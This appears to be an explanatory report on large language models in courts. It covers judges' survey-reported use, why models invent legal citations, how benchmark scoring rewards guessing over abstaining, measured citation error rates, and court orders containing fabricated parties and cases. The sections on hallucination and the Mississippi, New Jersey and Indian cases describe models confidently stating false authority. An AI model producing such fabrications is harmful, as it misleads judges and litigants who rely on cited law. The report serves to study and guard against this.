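# Hallucination, bias and opacity as objections to using large language models in judicial decision-making

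## How courts decide cases and where language models come in

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do the newer research features of Westlaw and Lexis, the two big American legal research databases. Judges and their staff now use these products to find cases and summarize long files, and sometimes to draft. A few researchers have had a model decide test cases by itself.

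Language models appeal to courts mainly because they could save time, and many courts have more cases than they can decide promptly. One US federal judge surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reported having between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at any one time. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in his Edinburgh speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026) that AI would speed up legal and judicial work and enter every part of it.

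Critics raise four objections. Models produce false statements of law and fact in the same assured prose as true ones. Their output can vary with a person's race, sex or other legally irrelevant factors. A court owes the losing side its reasons, but neither the parties nor the judge can find out why a model gave a particular answer. Developers also replace their models every few months, while a system of precedent needs decisions to remain stable long enough for people to rely on them.

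### One dispute, from claim to appeal

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord keeps her $1,500 deposit, citing a burn in the carpet. She sues. By statute in this imaginary state, a landlord has thirty days to return the deposit or send a list of deductions, and may deduct only for damage beyond ordinary wear.

The judge first has to find the facts. The tenant says the carpet burn was there when she moved in and produces a photograph. The landlord produces a move-in checklist that mentions no burn, but admits that he posted his list of deductions on the thirty-fourth day. The judge cannot look up who burned the carpet in a database, so he or she has to weigh the testimony and documents and, if the evidence is evenly balanced, apply a rule that determines who loses.

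Then the judge needs a rule of law. The statute sets a deadline but does not specify whether a landlord who misses it by four days loses every deduction or only owes something for being late. Suppose the state's appeal court held six years ago that a late landlord forfeits all deductions unless the tenant caused the delay. The judge must still apply that rule to this landlord, who complains that the tenant gave him no forwarding address until day twenty. Whether she "caused the delay" is a matter of application, fitting a general rule to particular facts, and sensible judges can disagree about it.

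Finally, the judge decides the case and writes down the reasons. According to *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of how AI comes up in federal litigation, a US federal opinion contains the factual background, the procedural history, the legal analysis and references to precedent. The loser can learn from it why he lost, and a higher court can check it. On appeal, judges usually leave findings of fact alone unless they are plainly wrong, but they decide questions of law afresh. A mistake about the burn may therefore survive an appeal, while a misstatement of the forfeiture rule should not. Few people will appeal over $1,500, however, so in small cases the first judge's mistakes tend to be final.

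The appeal court's ruling on late landlords is a precedent, an earlier decision that later courts must follow or give weight to. It binds the trial judge because it comes from a higher court in the same hierarchy, and because the appeal court had to settle the point to reach its result. The trial judge must follow it even if they think it is wrong. The only legitimate way to avoid it is to "distinguish" it by showing that the new facts differ in a way that matters to the rule. A ruling from a neighbouring state, or a remark the appeal court made in passing, is only persuasive, so the judge may choose whether to adopt its reasoning. In civil-law countries such as Spain and Brazil, judges start from a code, and most earlier decisions carry weight without being strictly binding, though certain rulings of Brazil's highest courts do bind other courts.

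A judge who cites a case is in effect claiming that a court with authority has already settled the point. If no such case exists, the judge's reasoning lacks the authority it relies on.

### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. After "the landlord must return the deposit within", the token "thirty" might get a high probability, "fourteen" a lower one and "purple" almost zero.

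The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers. In training, the program repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each prediction to make the right token more likely. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Because the training text includes statutes, judgments and commentary, a model picks up a great deal of law, and current models often answer legal questions correctly.

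A language model generates citations by predicting text, without consulting a law report. If a clerk asks for authority on late deposits, the model continues the text with what usually follows such a request: two surnames joined by "v.", a volume number, the abbreviation of a series, a page and a year. The same steps produce true and false citations, and both look equally right. Maranhão (2024), in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a report for the council that oversees Brazil's courts, says that developers train text generators to simulate what people write, not to depict facts faithfully, so they are not search tools.

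One of the American judges told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, put the same question to an AI product. The product cited eleven cases, ten of which were fake. This is a single anecdote about a product the judge could not name, so it gives no error rate, but it shows that a well-written memo is little evidence that anyone looked anything up. Vendors can add a search so that the model answers from documents the software has found, as the legal databases do. Jaitley and colleagues note that such tools can reduce the risk of fake cases, but that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to remove.

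### A ladder of uses

How much this matters depends on what the judge asks the model to do. The table sorts uses by how close they come to the decision, with the deposit case as an illustration. The percentages are from Jaitley and colleagues, whose list of tasks does not match the table's rows exactly. For instance, they did not ask whether a judge had reached a decision before drafting began.

| Rung | In the deposit case, the model... | US federal judges reporting such use |
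|---|---|---|
| Administration | transcribes the hearing, sorts the file | 4.5% |
| Searching and summarising | finds the ruling on late landlords, condenses the emails | 30.0% for legal research, 15.5% for reviewing documents |
| Drafting after the judge has decided | turns the judge's notes into a draft judgment | 1.8% draft and 2.7% edit documents filed in cases |
| Proposing an outcome | suggests that the tenant should win, and why | 4.5% to "inform decisions" |
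| Deciding | produces result and reasons, which the court issues as they stand | 1.8% to "make decisions" |

Only 110 judges answered this question, so 1.8% is two people, and nobody knows what those two meant by letting AI "make decisions".

Administrative support is the least controversial use of AI by judges. In *Judges On AI*, US District Judge Alan Albright examines how help with administrative work and organising materials could leave judges more time for contested issues. Judges whom the National Center for State Courts identified as early adopters also saw the biggest gain in administration, including speeches and training events, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some AI arrived without anyone deciding to adopt it. The Canadian Judicial Council, quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support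 the safe use of AI*, says judges already have AI for translation, grammar checking, speech recognition and legal research.

The volume of paper in a case is most burdensome when it has to be searched and summarised. *Judging AI* (2025), written by a federal judge who had presided over a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence, suggests that these tools might lighten the heaviest burdens. But an inaccurate summary can affect the decision. If it omits the tenant's photograph, the judge may find the wrong facts without ever having asked a model for an opinion. A judge in the American survey repeated a colleague's account of a transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified.

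When a judge uses a language model for drafting, it matters whether the judge has already decided the case. A judge who decides for the tenant and then asks the model to turn notes into paragraphs has determined the outcome, although the model may add reasons the judge did not have.

Tool-based use means these first three rungs, in which the model does a limited supporting task and a judge decides the case and takes responsibility for the text. Proposing an outcome falls just outside, even if a judge signs at the end, because the first view of who should win came from the model. The boundary is not sharp. One surveyed judge could imagine asking a model for alternative legal conclusions after chambers (the judge's office, with its law clerks and interns) had reached an answer, which is much safer than asking before.

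Spain's judicial council fined a judge over the use of ChatGPT in a ruling, as ZOL FM reported in *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia*. The official who brought the disciplinary case argued that the judge had used AI as a partial substitute for judging, though he did not object to AI itself. He asked for a fifteen-day suspension as well as a fine. The disciplinary commission rejected the suspension because it concluded that the judge had used AI to support his work, not to replace it.

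Language models have decided cases mainly in experiments. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave a popular model cases that human judges had already decided under nearly identical conditions. The model applied precedent correctly and followed the law more strictly than the judges had. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), researchers told GPT-5 that it was a federal district judge and asked whether Kansas or Nebraska law should govern the damages in a car-accident case. When a fixed rule made the answer depend on where the accident happened, changing the location changed GPT-5's answer every time. In an earlier experiment with real judges, the same change shifted the answers by 48 percentage points. Making the facts more sympathetic had no effect on GPT-5's answers but shifted the judges' by 36 points. Either of the judges' figures could be due to chance.

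*Judge AI* cautions against concluding that the model is the better judge, because its strictness closely matched that of a group of students whom most people would not consider fit to be judges. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether a good judge sometimes bends a rule to fit a case, and a test score cannot settle that question.

### How many judges use them

The American survey is the best count so far, mainly because its designers drew a random sample instead of inviting volunteers. They listed 1,738 active federal judges in four groups (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals), randomly selected about 29% of each group, and emailed those 502 judges in December 2025. They received 112 replies.

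Just over 60% of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used were Westlaw's AI research features, which 38.4% used at least rarely, and ChatGPT, at 28.6%. Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to use AI regularly, with 32.2% using it weekly or daily, compared with 13.9% of district judges. Staff seem to use AI somewhat more than their judges do, as 39.8% of judges said that others in chambers used it for legal research. Several judges said they did not know what their staff did with AI.

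The answers are not entirely consistent. When asked about particular tools, 38.4% of respondents said they never used any of them, but when asked about tasks, 51% said they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen judges said they used at least one of the tools but also said they did not use AI at work. The share of users among respondents is therefore 49% or 62%, depending on the question. The sampling error is about nine percentage points either way on a question that splits the judges evenly. The six replies from the appeals courts are too few to show much about those courts. Although the judges were selected at random, 390 did not answer, and they may use AI more or less than those who did. The study did not include state judges, who hear most American cases.

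No single policy on AI use dominates in judges' chambers. A third of the judges permit AI (25.9%) or permit and encourage it (7.4%), while 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. Judges with different policies still agree on a good deal. One judge who "encourages" AI forbids its use to generate the content of orders or opinions, and one who "prohibits" it lets clerks use Westlaw's version for research. The written comments repeatedly accept AI for research, if someone verifies the results, but not for writing. One judge is more permissive and does not care what clerks use, so long as the cases are real. Another is stricter and avoids AI for now because other judges have issued opinions with AI errors in them. Asked about AI training, 45.5% said that their court administration had offered none.

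Brazil allows a loose comparison. In May and June 2024 its National Council of Justice sent a questionnaire to every active judge, and 1,681 (9.1%) replied. Of those respondents, 49.4% had used a text-generating AI at some time, including privately; Maranhão puts the share who used it at work at about a sixth. The judges chose whether to take part, and they answered a year and a half before the Americans did, so the gap between a sixth and 60% is weak evidence of how the two countries differ.

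AI use in Brazil's courts has since grown fast. The council's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (CNJ, 2025) lists 157 AI projects, of which 128 began in 2024 or 2025, most of them using generative AI. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports new council data showing that judges' own use has also risen sharply. Only 5.5% of the judges systematically disclose when they use AI, so a Brazilian litigant cannot count on learning whether a model had any part in the case.

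## Why language models invent or misstate legal authority

When a language model cites a case that does not exist, researchers call the output a hallucination, meaning text stated as fact that is false or that its source does not support. The model writes citations by predicting text, but that alone does not explain why it invents a case instead of replying that it knows of none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model trained only to predict text will get some of them wrong. Developers then score their models in a way that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, so the guessing survives later training.

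### Facts without a pattern

Much of language follows regular patterns, which models learn well. After enough examples, a model spells "forfeiture" correctly even in new sentences. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict the next person's. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

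Their proof links writing to checking. A model assigns a probability to any statement, so one can use it as a checker that counts a statement as true if the probability exceeds a certain threshold and as false otherwise. Suppose this checker sits a test in which half the statements are true and half are false. Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (checker's error rate) − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ is the difference between how often the model and its training text produce statements above the threshold, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. The model will therefore write false birthdays if the checker cannot tell them from true ones, even when the training text contains no errors.

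The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough minimum for the error rate. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. It will rarely get a national capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

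The numbers in a case citation, like a person's birthday, cannot be worked out from the names involved. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) breaks down the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), in which 997 is the volume of the law report and 767 is the page that supports the point. A model can learn the numbers of a landmark case from the thousands of documents that repeat them, but a county court's ruling on a late deposit may appear in the training text once or never. The model still gets the form of the citation right, whether the case is real or imaginary, because all citations follow a regular pattern.

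The results of *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) fit this explanation. Alrajeh asked three freely available models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. For the European Union's GDPR, which lawyers and companies discuss widely online, the models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time. For Saudi Arabia's newer and less well-known law, they did so 6.5% to 40% of the time. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations fell within three articles of the right one, which makes them hard for a non-expert to notice. The models also reported a confidence of 0.8 or more for 91% of their fabricated citations, although the instructions allowed them to answer "unsure". Usage limits left Alrajeh with 372 of 720 planned answers, but the gap between the two laws is far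 too wide to be an accident of sampling. She inferred the role of training text without measuring how often each law appears in it.

### Why a guess scores better than silence

Later training could in principle solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed list of known facts and otherwise replies "I don't know", so false citations are not inevitable. The model has to learn to abstain when it lacks support for an answer. But of ten widely used AI tests that the researchers examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model and between training methods.

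Suppose a clerk asks a model for a trial-court decision about a landlord who returned a deposit late because the tenant withheld her address. The case is obscure, and the model's best guess at a citation has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still score higher if the chance were 1%. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses would give about thirty correct citations and seventy false ones, and the test would rank it above a model that always abstains.

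Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a level of confidence that the examiner chooses. If p is the chance of being right, the average score for guessing is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling the pt terms leaves p > t. To get the best score, a model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. The table compares the obscure case with a landmark case, for which the model's chance of being right is 95%. Both probabilities are hypothetical.

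| Required confidence (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing the obscure case (p = 0.30) | Answering on the landmark case (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.40 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | +0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −6.00 | +0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% level, but its own formula gives 3.)

Under any of these penalties, the model scores better by saying that it has no case on the obscure point, while still answering on the landmark one. The right threshold t depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A clerk who looks up every result can use a low threshold, because a false lead wastes only a few minutes. A judge who would sign the draft without checking it needs a threshold close to certainty.

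In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on real models. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet it scored slightly lower on plain accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models generate two answers to each question and abstain if the two disagreed. This reduced false answers in all four models but also reduced correct ones, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to the stakes.

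This shows that an incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which sells language models and so has an interest in blaming scoring rather than the product. The arithmetic is still sound. It also applies to models with a search tool, which face the same choice whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Five kinds of citation error

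The best-known and simplest failure is a wholly invented case. Liu and colleagues sort the errors in American court filings into five types. The examples below come from their collection, and all except the wrong page number appeared in real filings. A "holding" is what a court decided on a point of law.

| Error | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A litigant in Nevada without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | Look up the citation |
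| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. | Look up the number and compare the names |
| Wrong page | The researchers changed "830 F.3d at 514" in a genuine brief to "830 F.3d at 511". | Open the case at that page |
| Altered quotation | A plaintiff in Colorado put words about courts' power "to police themselves" in quotation marks and credited *Chambers v. NASCO*, a Supreme Court case that does not contain the quotation. | Search the decision for the exact words |
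| Misrepresented holding | A defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that plaintiffs must show the precise defamatory words. The decision does not address that point. | Read the decision and understand it |

One citation can have several of these faults at once. Non-existent cases and mismatched names are the easiest to catch, because anyone with a good database can look up the citation number, while wrong pages and misrepresented holdings are the hardest.

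Wrong page numbers are hard to spot because the case is real, the quotation may be accurate, and the page numbers often exist only in commercial publishers' editions. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in old briefs and asked six AI systems to find them, five missed wrong page numbers more often than any other type of error. The best system found all the non-existent cases but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. A wrong page number usually does little harm, though, and people make the same mistake. The test also turned up more than ten errors that lawyers had made before ChatGPT existed, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659".

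A misrepresented holding can change who wins. If a draft in the deposit case cites the state's real ruling on late landlords but omits the exception for tenants who cause the delay, a clerk who checks the name, number and page will find no error. Only someone who reads the ruling closely with this landlord's complaint about the forwarding address in mind will notice the omission. Even experts sometimes disagree over what counts as misrepresentation. When a senior member of the research team reviewed 40 of these examples, the two reviewers agreed on 95% and considered the rest borderline.

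### How the error rate changed

In 2024 Dahl and colleagues asked several models questions about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) recounts these results and notes how much models have improved since. In one task the models had to state the main holding of a case from its citation and year, and the original study judged an answer by whether two attempts agreed. Liu and colleagues took 300 answers from that task, of which 115 had passed the test of agreement, and checked them all against Westlaw. They could confirm only 42 of the 300 as correct, so agreement between two attempts is not enough to show that an answer is right.

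Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models do better by running the same 92 drafting requests through eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each was the default model for free users at the time. The researchers based the requests on real filings with false citations, working backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One request describes a poor plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny her a waiver of court fees, with citations to relevant cases. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the team checked in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American decisions.

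About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The count covers only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so the true share of faulty citations is higher for every model. However, the requests came from filings that had already gone wrong, which may make them harder than ordinary legal work. The results cannot be compared directly with the 58% that Dahl and colleagues reported in 2024, because they chose the cases themselves, whereas a model that drafts an objection chooses which cases to cite and can stick to familiar ones.

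Newer models' drafts can take more work to check even when the error rate is low, because they cite more cases per document. Suppose each citation has a 1.23% chance of being false, independently of the others. A draft with ten citations then has about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a draft with twenty has about a 22% chance. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a draft with ten citations has a 49% chance. At any of these rates, someone has to look up every citation to find the false ones.

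The cases that models cite have also become less familiar. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, which other documents had cited a median of more than 500 times, while the median for one of the GPT-4o models was 105. Less famous cases may suit the client's facts better, but a judge is less likely to recognize them, and free databases are less likely to hold them. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from briefs filed before ChatGPT and found no match in CourtListener for 2,854, or about 10%, so a failed search in a free database does not prove that a case is fake.

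### Models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of American case citations for the models released in 2026. The closest recent measurements concern statutes. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, gave 33 models 500 questions from decided Thai cases and checked every section of law that the models cited from memory. Among the best results, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Some small open models did very badly, and the worst invented 53% of its citations.

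This does not settle the matter for case law, where the rare-fact argument predicts more errors than with statutes. A statute book is a closed, numbered list (the researchers' collection covers about 106,000 Thai sections), whereas courts issue new decisions every day and most attract little comment. It is still reasonable to expect the leading models of late 2026 to invent fewer cases than GPT-5.1 did, since they have almost stopped inventing sections of a foreign code that few of their users ask about.

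Citing a real law for something it does not support is a more persistent error than inventing one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 numbered citations by 15 models and classed 53.2% as correct. Only 1.6% pointed to a law that does not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real one that did not support the statement. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for the best, GPT-5.4. An AI grader classified the citations, and three legal reviewers who checked a subset agreed with it in 91% of cases.

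False citations still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which tests whether models abstain when the right authority is missing, cites a public tracker that had logged 2,203 such incidents, 1,264 of them in 2026. The tracker's total depends on how many people use AI, which products they use and how often someone catches the mistake, so it can rise even as the best models improve.

### Judging a claim by its legal support

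A court needs to know more about a citation than whether it exists. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant", meaning that the law does not license the claim in the situation at hand. A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the jurisdiction and facts, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it.

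In their main example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a model whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit for appeals. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker that looks up the citation, or confirms that Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit, would miss the error. This error only makes the person hurry, but telling someone who lost to a private company that they have 60 days could make them miss the deadline and lose their chance to appeal.

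Models can also misstate the law by applying a version from the wrong date. In a Thai case from 2014, a woman claimed a social security payment after her sister's death, and the court refused because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added siblings the following year. A model that reads today's text cites the correct section but reaches the wrong result. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested this effect more generally by giving 13 models either the text in force at the time or the current text. Where an amendment had changed the rule, the current text lowered the quality of the answers by 0.45 points out of 10 but barely changed which sections the models cited, so a test that only compares section numbers would miss nearly all of this loss.

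A ruling's legal status matters most where courts must follow precedent. A model's draft might accurately describe a neighbouring state's ruling but treat it as binding on the trial judge, when it is only persuasive and the judge need not follow it.

The proposal also changes how to grade caution. A blanket refusal contains no false statement, so a true-or-false test does not mark it as false, while the usual accuracy test treats it like any wrong answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz would give credit for responses between a guess and a refusal. A good answer about the veterans' case could explain that the limit is normally 30 days but is 60 here because a federal agency is a party. If the user had not named the opponent, the model should ask who it was. Where courts disagree, the model should report the disagreement. It may argue for a change in the law if it says that it is doing so and discloses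 the opposing authority.

A test of this kind is expensive because lawyers have to do much of the grading. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours of expert time for 250 questions in one narrow field, and they admit that hard questions may take longer. Reviewers will also disagree about unsettled law, and Taranukhin and Shwartz would record that disagreement instead of forcing a single answer. Their own trial used only six questions, with three answers to each that they wrote themselves, which gave 42 pairs of claim and source. The trial shows that people can apply the labels, but it included no output from a real model, so it cannot show how often models fail in these ways. The Colombian figures suggest that unsupported claims are common, at least among weaker models. It is still unknown whether the full test would change anyone's view of which models are reliable, and Taranukhin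 and Shwartz accept that their case would be weaker if it rarely did.

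## False citations and facts in courts' own orders

In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that relied on statements from four people who appear nowhere in the case. Several courts have since admitted similar errors or had a higher court point them out. The Mississippi case is unusually well documented because the judge had to explain himself in writing and an appeal court then reviewed what he had done.

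### A restraining order in Mississippi

The case concerned House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. A group of teachers, students, parents and organizations sued in June 2025, arguing that the law was too vague and violated their freedom of speech. On 20 July Judge Henry T. Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that blocks a law until the judge can hold a fuller hearing.

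*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the errors in Judge Wingate's order in the Mississippi DEI case. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association. It quoted four phrases that do not appear in House Bill 1193 as if they were from the act, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". It stated that three universities had already cancelled DEI programs because of the law, although nobody had offered evidence of this. It also cited declarations (signed statements that serve as evidence) from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist". According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), two officials were listed as defendants although the plaintiffs had not sued them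 in those roles.

Most of these errors concerned something the judge had to decide. The plaintiffs said the law was vague, so its exact wording was central. They wanted an emergency order, and cancelled programs would be evidence that the harm had already begun. The list of plaintiffs mattered too. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi's Ban on Diversity Programs in Public Schools Will Remain Blocked* notes that the Supreme Court had limited federal judges' power to grant sweeping injunctions only a month earlier. If an order can protect only the people who sued, wrongly naming 11 others as plaintiffs may extend its protection to them.

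The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not object to a correction. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a new version, dated it 20 July, the date of the original, and took the original off the public docket, the court's official list of filings in a case. The new version cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeal court for the Fourth Circuit. Two local reporters, Vance and Bose (2025), checked the new version and reported in *AI ruling?* that they could not find the case.

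The state asked Judge Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain what had happened. It expected an appeal and argued that the higher court would need a complete record, according to News From The States. Wingate refused. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on Rule 60(a), which lets judges correct "clerical mistakes" and oversights. Judges normally use it for slips such as a wrong date or a miscopied sum. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Wingate also held that a court has no duty to preserve a superseded order once it has corrected the clerical errors.

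Wingate explained what had happened only after Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI product that searches the web and writes answers, as a "drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and had entered no confidential material. He said that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, but someone had docketed this one by mistake before any review. By "clerical", he wrote, he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the legal reasoning or the result. He said he had removed the order from public view so that no one, especially people without lawyers, would cite it.

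If an early draft went out by accident, that would explain why nobody had checked the first version. The letter does not explain how *Cousins* remained in the replacement, which chambers prepared after a warning.

Wingate also said that a second law clerk now reviews every draft independently, and that staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins*, because staff would not have found it on Westlaw. The second clerk can catch errors like the false plaintiffs, the false statutory phrases and the missing declarants only by comparing the draft with the complaint, the act and the evidence.

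### What the appeal court decided

In August 2025, after hearing both sides, Wingate granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the main parts of the law until a final ruling. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. Ten days before the argument, the court's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to discuss whether a different judge should take over the case.

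*Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, agreed at the hearing that the errors were serious but pointed out that AI had not told Wingate to grant the restraining order. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

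McDuff may well have been right about the outcome. Wingate blocked the law again a month later, after a proper hearing, so he would probably have blocked it in July with an accurate draft. But an appeal court can review only the written reasons. It cannot ask the judge what he thought before he read his clerk's draft, and some of the facts in that draft favoured the side that won.

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (No. 25-60496), the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. Judge Jerry E. Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to interpret it.

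The opinion contains two complaints, and only one is about fabrication. The false parties, quotations and declarants that Robinson and Arrington list were in the July restraining order, and *Cousins* was in its corrected version. The injunction under appeal was a later order. The panel's other complaint was that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, a kind of error that judges made long before AI and that appeal courts exist to correct. Smith combined the two complaints when he wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda. Wingate's letter links Perplexity only to the July draft, so there is no good reason to blame a model for how he read the precedents.

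The fabrications bear more directly on the change of judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for changing the judge, which it rarely applies, and Arrington reports that the panel found both satisfied. Both mainly concern impartiality, such as whether the judge could put aside views already expressed and whether an outside observer might doubt the judge's fairness. A clerk's carelessness does not obviously make a judge partial. The removal of the original order and the refusal to explain it fit the tests better, because they gave the state some reason to doubt that it was getting a fair hearing.

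The third judge on the panel, Catharina Haynes, joined only the opinion's last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case. Only two of the three judges therefore endorsed the criticism of Wingate.

### How false material reached other courts' orders

On the day Wingate replaced his order, Judge Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations, as ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports. In the opinion, he had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, and one of the company's lawyers had sent him a list of the errors. Neals later told Senator Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against chambers policy. As in Mississippi, the draft had reached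 the docket before the usual review. The policy failed partly because Neals had no way of knowing that the intern had broken it.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided in June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial judge's order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have written the order, which refused to reopen a divorce. In American trial courts, the winning side often drafts the order and the judge signs it. When the wife challenged the two cases on appeal, the husband's lawyer replied with a brief that contained more fake ones. The appeals court sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges suspected that the lawyer had used AI but did not establish it. Nothing suggests that the trial judge used AI, so a ban on AI in chambers would not have prevented the error.

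Courts disagree about what should happen when an order cites false cases but may still be correct. In August 2025 a junior judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, rejected objections to an official survey in a property dispute and cited four judgments that do not exist. The judge told the state's High Court that this was a first attempt at using an AI tool and that the citations had seemed genuine. The High Court let the order stand because the judge had applied the correct principles of law despite the false citations. The defendants then went to India's Supreme Court, which agreed in early 2026 to examine the matter and said that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, not an ordinary mistake.

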